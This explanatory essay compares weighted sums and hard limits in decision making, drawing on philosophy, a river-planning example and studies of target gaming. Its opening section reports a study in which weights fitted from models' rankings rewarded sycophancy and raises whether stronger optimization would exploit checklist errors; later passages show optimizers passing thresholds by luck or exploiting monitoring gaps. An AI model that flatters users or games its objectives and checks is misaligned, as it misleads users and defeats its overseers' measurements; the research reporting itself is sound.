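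### Turning a constitution into a weighted sum

Written principles for a model's behaviour can also become terms in a sum. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 checklist items on topics such as helping users, avoiding harm, honesty and human oversight. About 60 per cent of the items came from the sections on helpfulness and harm. In their experiments, they used 89 items that were relevant to the prompts and varied between answers.

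Three other language models ranked candidate answers using the constitution as a guide, and the researchers fitted weights that predicted each model's rankings. The researchers could then change a weight, select the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, and fine-tune the language model on those answers. The prompts, candidates and training procedure stayed the same, so differences between the trained models came from the weights.

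Raising the weight on helpfulness made all three models more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request left out of training. The researchers had chosen prompts for which the more helpful answer was also less safe, so the experiment tested how the models handle that conflict and does not show that greater helpfulness usually causes harm.

The models moved gradually between the two objectives instead of jumping to an extreme. Some other attributes stayed fairly stable. For example, changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments shifted the models' political lean but had little effect on harmfulness. Changing the weight on helpfulness, however, affected political lean somewhat, especially in one model. These results support using a sum to adjust behaviour, since a developer can see a weight, change it and predict the direction of the effect.

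Because the weights were visible, the researchers also noticed that those fitted to one model's rankings rewarded sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them), which the constitution discourages. They corrected the mistake by penalizing sycophancy. They also tested a version in which desirable behaviour could never have a negative weight and undesirable behaviour could never have a positive one, but enough helpfulness could still make up for harm.

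The gradual results come from a mild form of optimization. The program chose the best answer to each prompt from a fixed set of candidates, then trained the model on those choices. It did not let the model keep searching for new, higher-scoring answers. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether stronger optimization would lead the model to exploit errors in the checklist or sacrifice behaviour that the checklist omits.

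## How do hard limits fail, and what do they cost?

Planners can rarely guarantee that a river will survive a plan. Suppose a cautious plan has a 1.00 per cent chance of making the river collapse, and a generous plan, which doubles the town's water, has a 1.01 per cent chance. If preventing collapse has strict priority, the planner has to choose the cautious plan, because an extra one-in-10,000 chance of collapse outweighs any benefit to water users.

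### Can a strict priority cope with risk?

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how people can handle risk if they believe that some wrong, such as punishing the innocent, outweighs any quantity of lesser goods. They could refuse every action that might commit the wrong. But almost any action might commit it, just as anything a person does today might break a promise they have forgotten. They could give the wrong priority only when it is certain, but then the priority would hardly ever apply. Or they could set a risk threshold, such as 1 per cent, and count benefits only below it.

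In 2006, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued against thresholds with an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop either skier only by shooting. Under his moral theory, he should shoot skiers who mean to kill but must never shoot those who don't know what they are doing. Suppose he applies this ban only when the chance that a skier is unaware exceeds 10 per cent, and each skier has an independent 8 per cent chance of being unaware. He may shoot either skier but not both, because the chance that at least one is unaware is 15 per cent. He can avoid this result by judging each shot separately, but then he may kill both skiers with two bullets and not with a single bullet that hits both.

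The planner faces the same difficulty over time. If the limit on risk is 1 per cent per decision, a scheme with a 0.9 per cent chance of destroying the river is acceptable. After 100 such schemes, if the risks are independent, the chance that the river has been destroyed is about 60 per cent.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends the threshold by applying it separately to each person who might be wronged. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces a risk above 10 per cent of being wrongly killed. Huemer replies with the case of a soldier who can end a war in several ways. Shooting one man carries a 10.1 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. Destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, kills a million innocent people but exposes each person in the ten cities to a risk of only 10 per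 cent. With a threshold just above 10 per cent, the rule forbids the shot and allows the destruction of a city. The defence would not help the planner either, because every scheme endangers the same river.

A planner could instead apply the threshold to the whole series of decisions. Huemer objects that this would forbid criminal courts. Even if judges convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 100,000, a million convictions will almost certainly include an innocent person, so the total risk far exceeds a threshold of 1 per cent. The objection is much weaker for a project with a fixed length. A limit of 1 per cent over 30 years allows a risk of about 0.03 per cent a year, and the planner can divide that allowance between schemes. Somebody still has to choose the length of the period, and a planner who uses up the allowance early has none left for an emergency.

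### Is strict priority irrational?

The continuity axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, rules out strict priorities. Take three outcomes: the river collapses, nothing changes, or the town gets slightly more water. The axiom requires some gamble between the worst and the best outcome to be as good as no change. A small enough chance of collapse must therefore be worth taking for slightly more water.

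According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many people think $10 is not worth any risk of death. Yet they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though a car might kill them.

A strict priority can violate the continuity axiom and still be coherent. Hausner proved in 1954, in a theorem that Shakerinava and colleagues build on, that someone whose preferences meet all the other axioms still maximizes expected utility, but with a list of utilities in order of priority instead of a single number. But Stefánsson argues in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that people can't easily reject continuity for catastrophes alone. If someone maximizes a continuous quantity, such as lifetime income, and accepts continuity in easy cases, then modest further assumptions commit them to trade-offs involving catastrophe too.

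Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can keep ordinary expected utility by capping the total value of all lesser goods and giving the forbidden act a disvalue greater than that cap. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never permitted, but a risk of up to 10 per cent of killing one can be acceptable if enough lives are at stake.

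This works well for the planner. On a scale that ends at 100, the town's water is worth at most 60 points. If a collapse subtracts 6,000 points, no amount of water justifies adding more than 1 percentage point to the risk. The rise from 1.00 to 1.01 per cent lowers the expected score by 0.6 points, the value of one unit of water. A hundred such rises lower it by 60 points, so the penalty also limits the total risk from many small increases. But like the large weights discussed earlier, the penalty becomes too small if the score for water keeps rising as engineers supply more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that, with bounded utilities, an agent should be extremely cautious when outcomes are near the upper bound and gamble when they are near the lower one.

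### Ignoring very small risks

Other defenders of strict priority ignore risks below some tiny probability. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) shows that the result can depend on how finely they divide up the possible outcomes. For example, a pile of ten million identical pills might contain ten that are poisonous, while the rest cure headaches. If people may ignore any outcome less likely than one in five million, they can't ignore the one-in-a-million chance of handing a friend a poisonous pill. But if each poisonous pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in ten million, and all ten drop out of the calculation. If each headache pill also counts separately, every outcome drops out.

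Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Moral priorities under risk*, tried to avoid this collapse by comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome. This always leaves at least one outcome to consider, but Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change the decision. He proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes, those that would require a special explanation, rather than improbable ones. A fatal accident on a short, careful drive would require a special explanation, such as failed brakes. Drawing a poisonous pill at random needs no such explanation, so his proposal doesn't allow ignoring it, even if the odds are one in a billion.

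The planner would then guard against a familiar kind of dry year but perhaps not against sabotage upstream. Smith's approach gives stable answers once the division is fine enough, but it can classify a likely outcome as ignorable, because abnormal events are sometimes probable. He leaves that problem open. A planner who used the 6,000-point penalty would not need to decide which risks to ignore.

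### Why 40 and not 39.9?

Limits on probability create an abrupt jump, much like a floor that rejects a river at 39.9 and accepts one at 40.1. Nobody can easily explain why the highest acceptable risk is 0.1 per cent rather than 0.2 per cent.

Sharp limits do have practical advantages. Inspectors can check them, and officials can't bargain them down case by case. An arbitrary line may also be better than none, just as a voting age of 18 is useful even though people don't suddenly mature on their 18th birthday.

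A designer who doesn't want the score to change abruptly at the limit can use a penalty that starts earlier and grows. Suppose the planner subtracts 0.02 × (45 − r)² from V whenever the river is below 45. On the straight frontier, the best plan is again (60, 40), and falling from 40 to 39.9 now changes the score only slightly. But like an exact penalty, this one can fail when the optimizer improves. If each unit taken from the river supplies ten units to the town, taking one more unit adds 5.6 points to V, while the penalty never rises by more than 1.8 points per unit. The optimizer therefore dries up the river, which a true floor of 40 would have prevented.

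### Limits set before anyone knows the price

People often set a floor before they know how much it will lower V. The table shows the highest V the planner can reach under each of four floors for the river.

| Floor for the river | Straight frontier | Bends outward |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52.0 | 72.1 |
| 70 | 46.0 | 70.8 |
| 90 | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| 99 | 40.2 | 48.1 |

Raising the floor from 90 to 99 loses less than 2 points on the straight frontier and 14 points on the outward curve. Someone who chooses 99 because it sounds safer can't know which loss they are accepting. It can also be impossible to meet several limits at once. If the town insists on 60 units and anglers insist on a river health of 45, no plan on the straight frontier satisfies both.

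The choice between limits and weights can matter in practice. *Multiobjective Power Plant Siting Methods* (1980) describes two studies in which exclusion limits and weighted sums led to different candidate areas for nuclear plants.

An analyst can reduce the problem by calculating such a table before anyone commits to a floor, though this conflicts with the British manual's advice to set thresholds before seeing the scores. If the analyst publishes the cost of each possible floor and the reason for the one chosen, others can at least check whether that reason concerns the river.

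### Does refusing a trade-off hide it?

Keeney considers value trade-offs essential to good decisions with several objectives. On this view, a floor still involves a trade-off but leaves it unstated. On the straight frontier, raising the floor from 40 to 41 would take one unit of water from the town. Anyone who knows this and still stops at 40 has decided, without having to defend the decision, that one more unit of river health isn't worth one unit of water.

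Political behaviour gives some support to this view. The psychologist Philip Tetlock predicts that politicians faced with taboo trade-offs will conceal their part in the decision, delay it, or avoid any recommendation that people could trace to them. Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, blames the avoidance of trade-offs for the failure of many public consultations. After a 1980 law on low-level radioactive waste, the United States spent more than $600 million encouraging states to form regional agreements for long-term storage. By Gregory's account, none of these efforts succeeded, and most of the waste stayed where it was or went to temporary stores. He also cites a survey of participants in American watershed planning, fewer than half of whom said that taking part had helped to clarify the issues.

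Consultations stalled in these cases, but explicit trade-offs might not have prevented this, since few communities want radioactive waste, whatever they are offered in return. Gregory recognizes that some people feel deeply offended when asked to make trade-offs, and advises analysts to get their permission before asking explicitly.

Defenders of limits reply that some values have no exchange rate to reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods among four major challenges to expected utility theory. A common test for incommensurability is to improve one option slightly. Suppose someone can't rank a plan that saves a sacred lake against one that provides jobs. If the plans were equally good, adding one more job should make the person prefer the jobs plan. If it doesn't, the plans are not equally good, and no precise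 exchange rate describes the person's values.

Incommensurability explains why a stakeholder might refuse to state a weight, but it doesn't justify a floor. If the lake and the jobs can't be ranked, the lake has no priority over the jobs. A separate argument for floors comes from strong sustainability, the view in ecological economics that money and machines can't replace certain natural systems. A treatment plant can replace some of what a wetland does, but nothing can replace a drinking-water aquifer within a human lifetime once salt has ruined it. On this view, the floor marks the level below which the loss becomes irreversible, and ecologists can investigate where that is.

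This also limits what we can infer about someone's values from a floor. If biologists choose 40 because fish stop breeding below that level, they haven't compared the 41st unit's value to the fish with its value to the town, so inferring a tradeoff from their choice would misrepresent them. Keeney's argument is stronger when the evidence gives a range. If fish might stop breeding anywhere between 30 and 50, choosing a floor within that range means deciding how much water the town should give up for extra safety.

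### Measurement error at the floor

The optimizer's plan often lies exactly on the floor, so even with unbiased forecasts, the planner can miss it. Suppose the floor for river health is 40, and forecasts are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5. If the planner chooses a plan with a forecast of 40 and knows nothing else about the river, the true level will be below the floor about half the time.

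To be 95 per cent sure of reaching 40, the planner needs a forecast of about 48, which is 40 plus 1.645 standard deviations. This margin leaves the town with about 8 fewer units of water and lowers V by 1.6 points. The loss is moderate, but the calculation assumes the planner has only one plan to assess.

Searching through many plans makes the error worse, because a plan can pass by luck. For example, a set of plans might all leave the river at a true level of 35, but each forecast has an independent error.

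| Number of plans | Chance that at least one has a forecast of 40 or more | Chance that at least one has a forecast of 48.2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 97% | 8% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 98% |

An optimizer tends to select these lucky plans because letting the river fall to 35 frees more water for the town than actually keeping it at 40. With a thousand candidate plans, even the safety margin gives almost no protection.

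A weighted sum also favours plans with lucky forecasts, but an error of 5 in river health changes V by only 2 points. At a floor, the same error can decide whether the search accepts a plan. The best defence is to test the chosen plan again with fresh data. A plan with a true level of 35 has only a 0.4 per cent chance of passing a new test at 48.2, however many plans the search originally compared. The planner has to limit the number of retests, because if the optimizer supplies another candidate after every rejection, one will eventually pass by luck.

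### Gaming the threshold

People under pressure to meet a target also exploit its cutoff. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) describes how English health services responded to targets in the early 2000s. Ambulances were supposed to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some services "corrected" their records so that slower responses appeared to meet the limit. Emergency departments had four hours to deal with each patient, and some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock would start later.

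In *Effortless Perfection* (2014), Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang found a similar pattern in Chinese air pollution data. Officials received credit for "blue-sky days", on which a pollution index stayed at or below 100. In about half the cities studied, the reported readings had a suspicious break right at 100.

A limit can do more good than harm even when people game it. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the same four-hour target in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*. They found that it distorted medical decisions and led doctors to admit more patients, but also that waits became shorter and mortality fell by 14 per cent among the patients affected. A planner who expects some gaming can still prefer a hard limit, provided that the people being measured don't control the measurement.

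### What the limits leave out

A floor can move damage to something nobody has listed. Suppose the town can use at most 100 units of water and can also pump groundwater, which subtracts 0.5 points per unit for energy. Without a floor, the optimizer takes all 100 units from the river, because each one lowers river health by only 0.4 points. With a floor of 40, the river supplies only 60 units. Each unit of groundwater still adds 0.6 points for the town and subtracts only 0.5, so the optimizer pumps the remaining 40 from the aquifer, which the objective doesn't protect.

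The planner's report would show a healthy river, a full water supply and a rise in V from 52 to 56, but it would omit the emptying aquifer. The theorems on omitted attributes showed that weighted sums also fail to account for what they leave out, so this is no reason to prefer them. But a floor can lead the planner to do damage that it had no reason to do under the weighted sum.

Hard limits can fail in the same way when measurement has gaps. Some American monitoring stations record particle pollution only once every six days, on a schedule published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite data to show that particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on days when the monitors were running. An optimizer that must keep a river above 40 at one gauge on one day a week could meet the requirement by releasing water only on that day.

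The planner could add a floor for groundwater, but the optimizer might then draw from a neighbouring river. A limit on the activity itself covers more cases. If the planner caps the town's total withdrawals from all sources at 60 units, the town doesn't have to make up the difference from the aquifer or the neighbouring river. The cap would also block harmless sources, such as recycled waste water, unless someone lists them as exceptions. Leaving a harmless source off that list wastes an opportunity, but this is less serious than leaving a vulnerable source off a list of floors, which can lead to its destruction. Random inspections offer similar protection for measurements because the optimizer can't predict when to prepare for them.

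### Who gets a veto?

With many stakeholders, hard limits can rule out every plan. Suppose each group rejects a fifth of all plans, independently of the others. If ten groups have a veto, 11 per cent of the plans remain, and if thirty do, about 0.1 per cent remain. A large search could still find acceptable plans, since about 12 out of 10,000 would satisfy everyone. But searching more plans can't help when interests conflict directly, like the town's demand for 60 units and the anglers' demand for 45.

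If the current plan stays in force until everyone agrees on a new one, a veto is most useful to those who already benefit from the plan. Suppose the town now gets 70 units and the river 30. On the straight frontier, every improvement for the river takes water from the town, so a town with a veto can keep the current division forever. It can do this without openly defending the division, because making an impossible demand also prevents agreement.

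Vetoes can protect a few people whom a sum over many might sacrifice. If a plan gives 100,000 residents slightly more water and leaves a village of 200 with none, the total may well rise, but a veto lets the village stop the plan. A guaranteed minimum supply would protect the village almost as well without letting it block plans for unrelated reasons. The planner can ask each group to justify its minimum with evidence. The planner can also choose a fallback other than the current plan, so that nobody gains just by refusing to agree.

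Some conflicts will remain even when every demand is reasonable. The town and the anglers together want 105 units, but only 100 exist. Even cutting each floor by the same 2.5 units sets a trade-off rate, because it treats a unit of water for the town as equal to a unit of health for the river.
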